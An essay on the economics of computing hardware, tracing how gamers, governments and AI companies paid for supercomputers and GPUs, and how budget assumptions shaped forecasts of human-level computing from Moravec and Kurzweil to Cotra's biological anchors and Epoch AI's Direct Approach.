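Japan's Earth Simulator, completed in 2002, showed that a government could still build the world's top-ranked supercomputer with specialised processors. It used custom vector processors and cost about $500 million, including its building. At its benchmark speed of 35.9 teraflops, that was about $14 per megaflops, whereas Avalon, a Linux cluster at Los Alamos, had cost about $6.40 per megaflops in 1998. But the Earth Simulator ran an actual atmospheric simulation at 74% of its benchmark speed, while prizewinning scientific programs typically ran at about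 half the benchmark speed of the top machine. McCalpin's point about memory still applied to the problems he cared about.

Better chips were only part of the reason why supercomputers improved so fast. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, separated the speed of each processor from the number of processors in a machine, leaving out systems with vector processors or accelerators such as GPUs:

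| Yearly growth factor | Up to 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each processor | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Number of processors in a new machine | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| The two multiplied | 1.87 | 1.55 |
| Measured speed of systems on the list | 1.91 | 1.55 |

Supercomputer speed grew about a thousandfold in eleven years at the earlier rate, but only about a hundredfold at the later rate. A forecast that extended the earlier trend from 2008 would have been ten times too high by 2019, even though processors kept improving exactly as before. The mass market supplied faster processors, but institutions decided how many to put in each machine.

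Supercomputer speed has not simply followed the number of chips sold. In *Supercomputing with Commodity CPUs*, Rajovic, Carpenter and colleagues (2013) asked whether phone chips would take over supercomputing next. People bought five times as many smartphones as PCs in 2017, yet Intel and AMD, the two main makers of PC processors, still supplied the main processors in almost 92% of Top500 systems in June 2026. Most of the added speed came from graphics chips.

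### From games to neural networks

A graphics chip does similar arithmetic on many pixels at once, so it needs a fast flow of data from memory. Gamers were therefore paying for something close to the memory performance that McCalpin had expected ordinary buyers not to want.

Many scientific calculations used the same kind of arithmetic as graphics, but to run them on graphics chips, scientists at first had to write them as drawing tasks. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write general calculations for its chips in a version of an ordinary programming language. Nvidia paid for CUDA itself, when most of its revenue came from graphics. Programs for physics, chemistry and oil exploration followed, and *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* reproduces Nvidia's list of them, with speed-ups of 5 to 34 times over ordinary processors. Nvidia chose programs that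 suited its chips, so the list doesn't show how much a typical program would speed up.

Two failures from the same years help to explain why Nvidia's chips succeeded. Sales to gamers could fund a parallel chip, but scientists adopted one only if they could program it. ClearSpeed, a company founded to make highly parallel chips for technical users, had to shrink after three years because it sold too few. IBM, Sony and Toshiba had enough buyers for their Cell processor because Sony put it in the PlayStation 3 in 2006. But programmers found it very difficult to use, and the companies discontinued the line three years later.

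Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numbers, date from the late 1950s. Interest in them had faded by the late 1990s, partly because computers were too slow to train even modest ones. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network called AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that had launched at about $500 each. Training took five to six days. Each card had only 3 GB of memory, so they split the network between the two.

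AlexNet won an annual image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best program of the year before. Every winner for the next several years used neural networks and GPUs. Gamers had already paid for the development of GPUs, which could run neural networks. No university group could have spent the tens of millions of dollars needed to design a new specialised chip for what was then an unfashionable method.

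Institutions soon paid for more suitable chips. In 2013 Google calculated that if people used its voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as many data centres to run its neural networks. It spent 15 months and, by outside estimates, tens of millions of dollars designing its first TPU. Nvidia's revenue from data centres more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2017, and about half of those sales were for neural networks.

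The history of the GPU therefore supports each view for a different period. Individual buyers drove GPU development until about 2012, when nobody in AI research could have commissioned a chip like the GTX 580. Within a few years, companies with large budgets were deciding what the next chips would be good at.

### Cryptocurrency miners among the gamers

Nvidia had trouble telling who was buying its gaming cards. Cryptocurrency miners earn digital money by running calculations that verify transactions, and GPUs did this well for some currencies. When cryptocurrency prices soared in 2017, miners bought gaming cards from the same shops as gamers, and Nvidia counted the revenue as gaming.

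In 2018 cryptocurrency prices fell and miners stopped buying graphics cards. This left shops and distributors with more mid-range cards than gamers wanted, and Nvidia sold fewer new ones while they cleared their stock. Its gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was $954 million, 45% less than a year earlier. Weak demand in China also contributed to the fall.

The US stock-market regulator, the SEC (2022), later found that Nvidia had failed to tell investors how important cryptocurrency mining was to its gaming revenue in two consecutive quarters of its 2018 financial year (roughly calendar 2017). Nvidia had linked other parts of its business to cryptocurrency, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia fined $5.5M for failing to mention crypto miners* reports that the SEC thought this implied gaming was largely unaffected. Nvidia paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

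Nvidia apparently knew that miners were buying its cards, but misjudged how many would be left over when they stopped. According to a summary of the order in an NYU database, the company had information showing that mining was a significant factor. ZDNet's *SEC issues Nvidia $5.5m fine over inadequate cryptomining disclosures* reports that senior managers wanted to capture the miners' demand while protecting the gaming business.

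Outside forecasters were in a worse position. Anyone who extended the growth in "gaming" sales would have mistaken miners' purchases, which depended on the prices of a few digital currencies, for demand from millions of players. Miners could be individuals with one card or businesses with thousands, and the figures did not show which were driving sales.

### Thompson and Spanuth's argument

Thompson and Spanuth argue that the cycle of sales and investment behind general-purpose processors can also reverse. When processors improve more slowly, customers replace them less often. By 2016 Intel reported that people were keeping computers for five to six years instead of four.

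The cost of a leading chip factory had risen 11% a year for twenty-five years, to about $7 billion, while the chip market grew only 5% a year. The number of companies with the most advanced factories fell from 25 in 2002 to 4 by 2016. Intel began introducing new generations of manufacturing every three years instead of every two, which spread its costs but gave customers even less reason to upgrade.

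Slow progress also makes specialised chips more attractive, since ordinary processors take longer to catch up with them. As the biggest users switch to specialised chips, their money no longer pays for better general-purpose processors. Those processors then improve even more slowly, which gives more users reason to switch.

In Thompson and Spanuth's model, one specialised chip costs as much as the whole series of ordinary processors that it competes with. The specialised chip wins if

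Pₛ / Pᵤ > (eʳᵀ − 1) / rT

Here Pₛ / Pᵤ is how many times faster the specialised chip is than today's ordinary processor, and r is the natural logarithm of one plus the ordinary processor's yearly improvement. T is how many years the user could stay supplied with ordinary processors for the price of the specialised chip. The right-hand side is the average speed of the ordinary processors over those years, relative to today's speed.

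T depends on the size of the order. They assume that each chip of either kind costs $50 to make, that an ordinary processor carries another $50 of fixed costs and lasts four years, and that a specialised design costs $30 million. If buyers want 81,000 specialised chips, the design adds about $370 to each, for a total of $420. That is 4.2 times the cost of an ordinary processor, so T is 4.2 times four years, or about 17 years. If ordinary processors improve by 8% a year, they will average about twice today's speed over that time, so a specialised chip must be at least twice as fast to pay off. If they improve by 48% a year, it must be about 110 times as fast.

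The table gives the number of chips needed for three speed-ups, with the corresponding T in brackets:

| Speed-up from specialising | Ordinary processors improve 48% a year (2000–2004) | Ordinary processors improve 8% a year (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 (16 years) | 15,000 (82 years) |
| 10 times | 167,000 (9 years) | 27,000 (46 years) |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 (3 years) | 81,000 (17 years) |

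The lower thresholds are not realistic production targets because they depend on users keeping a chip for 46 or even 82 years. The model is more useful for showing how strongly the decision depends on the progress of ordinary processors. At first, it leaves out the cost of new software. At Thompson and Spanuth's figure of $11 a line, rewriting a 100,000-line program adds about $1 million, and rewriting Microsoft Office would add about $500 million. Once users have paid this cost, they are also less likely to switch back.

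Some users cannot switch to specialised chips. Databases have plenty of buyers, but they process transactions in an unpredictable order and often cannot handle them in parallel. If two people each try to withdraw $100 from an account that holds $125, the bank must not approve both at once. Climate modellers have calculations that suit a specialised chip, but there are too few of them to justify designing one. Other users don't know what they would do with a faster processor until they have one, so they cannot promise to buy it.

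The argument is weakest on how much of the slowdown comes from lost customers. Thompson and Spanuth themselves name physical limits as the most important outside cause. After about 2005, manufacturers could no longer make chips run much faster just by shrinking their parts. The timing supports this, because improvement in performance per dollar had already fallen to 8% a year by 2008–2013, and only a handful of Top500 machines used specialised processors before 2010. Customers who left later cannot have caused that fall, although their departure could have made recovery harder.

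### Specialised chips since 2018

The prediction that large users would leave has held up well. The Next Platform (2025) found that machines with accelerators, mostly GPUs, provided 86.2% of the Top500's total performance in November 2025. By June 2026, 276 of the 500 systems had accelerators, 21 more than six months earlier, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

The fastest computer on the November 2026 list, China's LineShine, uses a custom processor with 304 cores. Its total of 13,789,440 cores implies 45,360 of these processors. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, that would be enough to justify designing a chip ten times faster than an ordinary one at the slow rate of progress, but far too few at the fast rate. The model assumes a design cost of $30 million, which is too low for a leading chip today, and American export controls give China a reason to design its own processors even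 at a loss.

Evidence that everyone else has fallen behind is weaker. In supercomputers without accelerators, the speed of each processor kept growing by 45% a year until at least 2014, including the years for which Thompson and Spanuth put growth in performance per dollar at 8%. The two measures can differ if processors became more expensive, and also because extra cores, which many office programs cannot use, raise a processor's score on the Top500's test. A climate modeller whose program runs on many cores may have lost much less than someone whose program runs on one.

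Ordinary processors can also benefit from money spent on specialised ones. AMD, whose share of Top500 systems had risen to 38.4% by June 2026, has its processors made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's GPUs and chips for phones. Buyers of AI chips therefore help pay for manufacturing advances that AMD can use in ordinary processors. Thompson and Spanuth's cycle fits Intel better, because Intel relied mainly on sales of its own processors to pay for its factories.

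Supercomputer owners seem to be replacing their machines less often. Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 systems on each TOP500 list were new. In November 2026 only 27 were, which TOP500 (2026) describes as the lowest number ever by a wide margin. Slower progress would cause such a drop, but so would a chip shortage, if AI companies were outbidding universities and laboratories.

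## Forecasts of human-level computing, 1988 to 2023

From the 1980s onward, a few researchers tried to estimate when a computer would match the human brain. They needed an estimate of the brain's computing power in operations per second, a trend for the price of computing, and a figure for how much someone would spend on the machine. They argued at length about the brain and graphed prices carefully, but usually settled the budget in a sentence or two, even though changing it can move the forecast date by thirty years.

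### The brain in operations per second

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robots already ran programs that did a similar job. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina took a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and scaling up by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, for the whole brain.

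Scaling up from the retina by size is the weak step, because nobody knew whether a cubic centimetre of cortex does as much computation as a cubic centimetre of retina. Anders Sandberg, who contributed to *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) along with the economist Robin Hanson, instead counted signals between groups of brain cells and got 10¹⁶.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the answer to 10¹⁷. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) fell between the two. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10¹⁶. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) records that he had used the same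 figure in a 1999 book, for a $4,000 device. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, lowers the estimate to 10¹⁶.

| Forecast | Brain, operations a second | Computing per dollar doubles every | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's book *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10¹³ | 18 months (implied by the two dates) | $10 million supercomputer, or $1,000 personal computer | Before 2010, or by 2030 |
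| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 12 months in the late 1990s | $1,000 computer | Before 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 12 to 18 months | The world's fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 (low estimate) or 2015–2024 (high), and up to ten years later for AI laboratories |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 12 months, and shortening | $4,000 device | 2019 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | 12 months, and shortening | $1,000 of computing | About 2023 |

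Excluding the 1988 book, estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, or ten doublings. Using the highest estimate instead of the lowest therefore delays the forecast date of human-level computing by ten to fifteen years.

Moravec knew that supercomputers would be fast enough for a humanlike machine within about a decade, but he did not expect anyone to dedicate one to AI. "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human", he asked, when ordinary humans were cheap and plentiful. He thought a humanlike machine would make economic sense only when it cost less than a person, and he used $1,000 as the price.

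Bostrom based his forecast on the fastest computer in the world, whoever owned it, and then allowed up to ten years for AI laboratories to get one like it. He thought the wait would be shorter if funding agencies came to appreciate what human-level AI could do. But he expected even massive extra funding to make the fastest computers only modestly faster in the short term, because the American government was already paying $94 million for a machine that did 3 trillion operations a second.

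Kurzweil forecasts when one customer could buy the computing power of a human brain for the price of a personal computer. His 2001 equations include the world's total spending on computing, which grows exponentially and adds to the knowledge of how to build better computers. But each milestone is still the year in which a fixed sum buys that much computing power.

Only one of Kurzweil's forecasts bases its date on total spending. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he projected in his 2005 book that annual world spending on computation would rise from over $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030. If $1,000 then bought 10¹⁷ calculations a second, each year's new computers would together perform 10²⁶ a second, which Kurzweil equated with the capacity of all living human brains. He put the "singularity", a rupture in human history, in 2045, when each year's new computers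 would have a billion times that capacity. AI Impacts found no clear reason for choosing a billion as the threshold.

### From a $1,000 machine to a billion-dollar one

Suppose the computing that a dollar buys doubles every T years. A buyer with budget B then reaches a given speed ahead of a buyer with a smaller budget B₀ by

T × log₂(B ÷ B₀) years

A billion dollars is a million times $1,000, and a million is about 20 doublings. The billion-dollar buyer is therefore about 20 years ahead of the $1,000 buyer if each doubling takes 12 months, 30 years ahead if it takes 18 months, and 40 years ahead if it takes two years, so the budget matters more when chips improve more slowly.

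Starting from Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000 in 2030, and working backwards at one doubling every 18 months, gives these dates:

| Price of the machine | Year it reaches 10¹⁴ operations a second |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2030 |
| $1 million | 2015 |
| $100 million | 2005 |
| $1 billion | 2000 |

Real machines kept close to this schedule. In a postscript, Bostrom noted that the US Department of Energy had ordered an $85 million computer, for delivery in 2000, that would do 10 trillion operations a second. Ten of them would have cost $850 million and done 10¹⁴ operations a second in total. They would not necessarily have matched a single machine ten times as fast, but Bostrom expected brain simulations to divide easily among many processors. By October 2005 a single supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. He noted that no dramatic breakthrough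 in general AI had come with it.

Moravec's own dates moved in the way the formula predicts. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his expectations had changed over thirty years:

| When he made the forecast | Operations a second | Who would pay | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
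| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A government making the kind of effort it put into weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | The buyer of a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | The buyer of a $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec remembered the third price as $10,000, though *Mind Children* gave $1,000. Either way, his forecast date moved back by about 46 years between the first forecast and the last. His estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold, which accounts for ten of those years at one doubling every 18 months. The fall in the budget from about $3 billion to $1,000 accounts for about 32 more. Most of the delay therefore came from his no longer expecting a government to pay for the machine, and little of it from greater pessimism about chips.

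### One MIPS for thirty years

Moravec had good reason to expect small budgets. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, ordinary computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, yet AI programs went on running at about one MIPS. AI researchers kept buying cheaper machines instead of faster ones:

| Period | Typical machine for AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | DEC's PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
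| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Between the 1970s and 1990, the price of one MIPS fell by a factor of a thousand, and so did the amount spent on each machine. The American government had supported AI after the launch of Sputnik in 1957 in case the Soviet Union developed it first. Military support fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and a growing number of research groups then had to share modest funds. Habit also played a part. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders and Moravec's adviser, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

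Once a research computer cost only $1,000, researchers didn't need cheaper ones, so the falling cost of computing began to give them faster machines instead. AI programs had 30 MIPS of computing power by 1994 and 500 by 1998, after about nine doublings in eight years.

In Moravec's own examples, a few kinds of AI escaped the freeze because they attracted large budgets by promising profit, prestige or military advantage. Intelligence agencies and oil companies used the largest computers to find patterns in satellite images and seismic data. Computer makers lent their best machines to chess programs for the publicity. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer when playing chess, 6,000 times as powerful as the computer an ordinary AI program had a year later.

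Hanson asked whether Moravec meant that progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one anybody has. The distinction matters for the freeze. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis also known as *AI and Compute*, later found that the computation used for well-known results doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. At that rate, it would have grown about 30,000-fold in the thirty years when Moravec saw almost no growth. OpenAI's older figures are accurate only to within a factor of ten and cover only selected well-known results. They also count total operations, which a researcher can increase by running a slow computer for longer. The two accounts are compatible if most researchers had little growth in computing power while a few had access to much more.

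Hanson added that if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the rest. Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers cost $100,000 a year each, and their computers cost the same, for a total of $200 million a year. Each computer starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year, so the computers reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and gives each a $10 million computer, they reach that speed in year 14.

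Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model omitted how discoveries depend on the numbers of people and computers. He added that without some penalty for crowding, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

Both kept the total at $200 million a year. By late 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. In Moravec's model, that sum gives each of the thousand researchers $40 million of computing, which moves the date to year 12 without cutting the number of researchers.

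Moravec also explained why someone might spend so much. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in each robot, to learn from huge amounts of data and then pass the finished program to any number of robots. A developer that sells a million copies for $1,000 each takes in $1 billion, so it can afford a very expensive computer to train the program. His $1,000 limit makes sense for the computer that runs one artificial worker, but not for the one that trains the program all the workers share.

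### How the brain-based price forecasts turned out

Moravec's price forecast looks good. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts Nvidia's H100 chip at about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar, at 16-bit precision. At that rate, 10¹⁴ operations a second costs about $4,500. If operations per dollar improved by 49% a year, the recent average for AI chips, the price would fall to $1,000 in about four years. At 30% a year, it would take about six. The comparison slightly favors his forecast, because 16-bit multiplication is easier than the general instructions he had in mind. Leaving out inflation works against his forecast, because $1,000 bought more in 1998.

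He meant this date for the hardware only. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines of the same speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

Kurzweil was far too optimistic about prices. His 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second costs about $900,000 at the H100's rate, 900 times the $1,000 he expected it to cost around 2023. His 1999 forecast for 2019 missed by even more. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* found that an iMac Pro costing over $10,000 could do about 11 trillion operations a second that year, about 1/1,800 of his figure. Other machines offered cheaper computing than an iMac, but none was cheap enough to close the gap.

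This is partly because Kurzweil expected the yearly doubling to keep speeding up. He also assumed that chips for neural networks would do each calculation at least a hundred times more cheaply than ordinary processors. AI chips did become much cheaper per calculation, but the H100 figure already includes that gain. At 49% improvement a year, a factor of 900 takes another 17 years.

He underestimated how much the world would spend. His "conservative" figure was $1 trillion a year by 2030, but OpenAI put the world's yearly hardware budget at $1 trillion in 2018. Although the two figures may not count exactly the same purchases, spending seems to have reached that level about a decade early.

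Both of Bostrom's forecasts held up, at least for his lower estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second. Blue Gene/L passed that speed within his window of 2004 to 2008, and he allowed AI laboratories up to ten more years to reach it, or until 2018 at the latest. OpenAI reported that the large experiments of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs, each capable of 5 to 10 trillion operations a second, which gives a total of 5 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. The laboratories caught up on time, without a supercomputer from a funding agency, because gamers had paid for the GPU's development.

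### "AI and Compute" and the limits of cost

Operations per second measure how fast a program can run. By 2018, forecasters were more interested in training, so they counted the total operations needed to produce a model. OpenAI found that this total had doubled every 3.4 months in the largest training runs since 2012, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition program trained on two gaming graphics cards, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go. Better chips explained part of this growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

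OpenAI stated its spending assumptions loosely. It said the largest training runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy. Most neural-network computing went into serving users, so companies could move chips from that work to training, or afford many more. The world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". It said the trend could last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough.

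Growth at that rate would soon reach its limits. If the largest run used $5 million of hardware in 2018, computation grew tenfold a year and chips became 40% more cost-effective a year, spending would have to grow about sevenfold a year. It would pass $1 trillion in 2024 and the whole output of the American economy in 2026. Within weeks of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast" in *Interpreting AI compute trends* and asked what would happen if it continued.

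The growth had already stopped. A 2021 note, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings. Laboratories could have bought more chips in those years, so the pause is a reason not to assume that willingness to pay rises by itself.

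Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University concluded in 2022 that the 3.4-month doubling could last at most a few more years, because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply and thousands of processors are hard to coordinate. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and less on computing power.

As predicted, computation could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, but cost had not ended the growth by 2023. AlphaGo Zero, published in late 2017, took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations to train, by OpenAI's figures. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023, or 140 times as many. That is about seven doublings in five and a half years, or one every nine months. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced nineteen, and a total about 4,000 times higher than GPT-4's.

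Sevilla and colleagues, who went on to found Epoch AI, had already found the slower rate in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They estimated that training computation doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They treated very large models from around 2015 onwards as a separate group. Most of these came from companies with big budgets, and their computation doubled about every ten months. The paper describes what developers did and makes no assumption about spending, but anyone who extrapolates its trends is assuming that budgets will keep rising too.

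### Cotra's path of spending

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explicitly included the budget in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). The report forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as deeply as industrialisation did. The "anchors" are biological quantities used to estimate how much computation training might take. One is the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. Another is the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which is larger by many powers of ten.

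Cotra's central assumptions about money, in 2020 dollars, were:

- the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025
- that cost doubles every two years afterwards
- it never exceeds 1% of the output of the largest economy, which grows by 3% a year
- a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years

The median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

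On this path, spending reaches the 1% limit in about 2042, at roughly $400 billion for a single run. If spending doubled every year instead, it would reach the limit in about 2033. Cotra's budget passes $233 billion in late 2040. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* extrapolates past costs and reaches the same sum in 2040. Its 90% range runs from 2033 to 2062, however, so the matching dates are weaker evidence than they seem.

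The 1% limit rests on comparisons with the largest national projects. According to Epoch AI, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American output at its peak and the Apollo programme 0.8%, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in today's economy. But a government paid for those projects and did not expect to sell the results. A company that expects its model to do a large part of the world's work could rationally spend more, provided investors believe it.

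### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a forecasting model from 2023, replaced the biological anchors with measurements of AI itself. As language models get more computation, their writing gets steadily harder to distinguish from a person's. Epoch AI extended this trend to the point where an expert could not tell an AI's scientific paper from a human's, and assumed that reaching this point would be enough for transformative AI.

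It starts from an estimate of $61 million for the largest training run of 2023 and lets this grow by 146% to 246% a year. The ceiling lies somewhere between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output. On the model's figure of $117 trillion for 2023, that is anything from $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. (These are 80% ranges, and the model draws at random from them thousands of times.) Spending slows as it nears the ceiling, according to

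actual spending = L × (1 − e^(−S/L))

where S is what spending would be without a limit and L is the limit. When S equals L, the developer spends 63% of L.

Until October 2023, Epoch AI assumed that spending on a training run would grow by 34% to 91% a year, a range based only on the very largest runs. It then switched to the trend for all significant training runs. At the midpoint of the old range, about 63% a year, the cost of a run rises from $61 million to $10 billion in 2033 or 2034. At the midpoint of the new range, it reaches $10 billion in late 2027. The choice of which past buyers to count brought the date forward by about six years, although no fact about chips or algorithms had changed.

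With the new range, the model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, and the probability of it arriving by 2030 was 57%. Epoch AI presented these figures as the result if the trends continue, not as its overall view.

### Price errors and budget errors

The $61 million estimate makes it possible to separate the two kinds of mistake:

| Forecast | Error in computing per dollar | Error in the budget |
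|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Small so far | At least 61,000 times too low by 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | About 900 times too optimistic in 2023 | At least 61,000 times too low by 2023 |
| Cotra, 2020 | About 2 times too pessimistic in 2025 | 1.4 to 2.7 times too high in 2025, if spending kept to the Direct Approach's trend |

The budget errors for Moravec and Kurzweil are minimums because $61 million covers only the use of the hardware for one run, and buying it costs more. Even so, $61 million spent on H100s would provide about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, 67 times what Kurzweil thought a human brain required. The largest buyers far exceeded that requirement in 2023, even though chips were 900 times less cost-effective than he expected.

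Cotra's errors are small and partly cancel. The Direct Approach put computation at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2023, the level Cotra expected in 2025. Two more years of growth at 49% a year would raise it to about 9 × 10¹⁷. Spending of $61 million, growing at the Direct Approach's rates, would reach $370 million to $730 million in 2025, compared with Cotra's $1 billion. Multiplying these figures gives 3 × 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest run, compared with Cotra's 4 × 10²⁶. This checks one projection against another, because developers seldom publish what a run cost. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra's report with predicting the AI boom, and the report's spending forecast was much closer than those of the 1990s.

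Cotra's two-year doubling time for spending now looks slow. Epoch AI's *Ben Cottier*, a page of that researcher's work, reports in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year. After accounting for the 49% annual improvement in chips, spending on the largest site grew about 2.2-fold a year, doubling in less than eleven months.

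A single training run, however, accounts for only part of a data centre's cost. A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the equipment lasts five years and a developer devotes the whole site to one run for 100 days, the run's share of these costs is about $2.3 billion. Cotra's spending path reaches that sum in mid-2027.

A forecast of the largest run also leaves out most of the computing that developers buy. Anthropic alone spent $433 million on computing in 2023, seven times the estimated cost of that year's largest run. Such budgets also cover serving customers and the experiments that come before a final run, which Epoch AI counts separately in its breakdown of OpenAI's spending. The forecasts from Lohn and Musser, Cotra and the Direct Approach all cover what a developer would pay for one enormous run, but developers have also paid for many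 smaller ones.

Along with money and chip prices, different assumptions about algorithms help explain the gap between Cotra's 2052 and the Direct Approach's 2029. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed about every two years. The Direct Approach started from a rate measured in image recognition, 0.4 powers of ten a year, which halves the computation needed every nine months. Over ten years, the slower rate cuts the requirement 32-fold and the faster one 10,000-fold. Cotra's budget would have to grow for more than 16 years to make up the difference.

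## Who has bought and used AI chips since 2022

Moravec, Cotra and the other forecasters had to guess who would pay for large amounts of computing. Chip sales since 2022 partly show who does. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since then, or about 36-fold in three years. A few companies own most of these chips, but much of the computing serves other companies' products.

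### Owners at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 63% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Its earlier estimates for the same dates were about 60% and two-thirds. The revision suggests that the share is uncertain by several percentage points, but it rises by seven or eight points in both versions.

Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of these (plausible range 3.1 to 4.5 million). The other four of the biggest American hyperscalers relied mainly on Nvidia chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's total, less than any one of these five. Epoch AI warns that the H100-equivalent is a better measure for training than for inference (running a finished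 model for users), because inference depends more on memory.

Five hyperscalers hold 71% of AI computing, which is mild concentration compared with some of the industries that supply them. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives cloud platforms a score of 1,410, equivalent to about seven companies of equal size. American regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The advanced packaging that joins an AI chip's parts together scores 8,100. If Google holds 25% of AI computing and the other four hyperscalers split 46% equally, the five contribute about 1,150 points, so chip ownership looks roughly as concentrated as the cloud business.

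### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Most owners don't publish how many AI chips they have, so Epoch AI infers the numbers, mostly from Nvidia's sales. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how that half is divided. Their estimates for 2024 average about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from Microsoft, 11% from Meta, and 8% each from Amazon and Google.

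Epoch AI then compares these shares with each company's capital spending, which is the money spent on buildings and equipment. If Meta had still accounted for only 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Nvidia's products would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024. That is implausible because Meta was rapidly expanding its AI work in 2025, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%. This check works less well for Google and Amazon because both also spend heavily on their own chips, and Amazon spends heavily on warehouses too.

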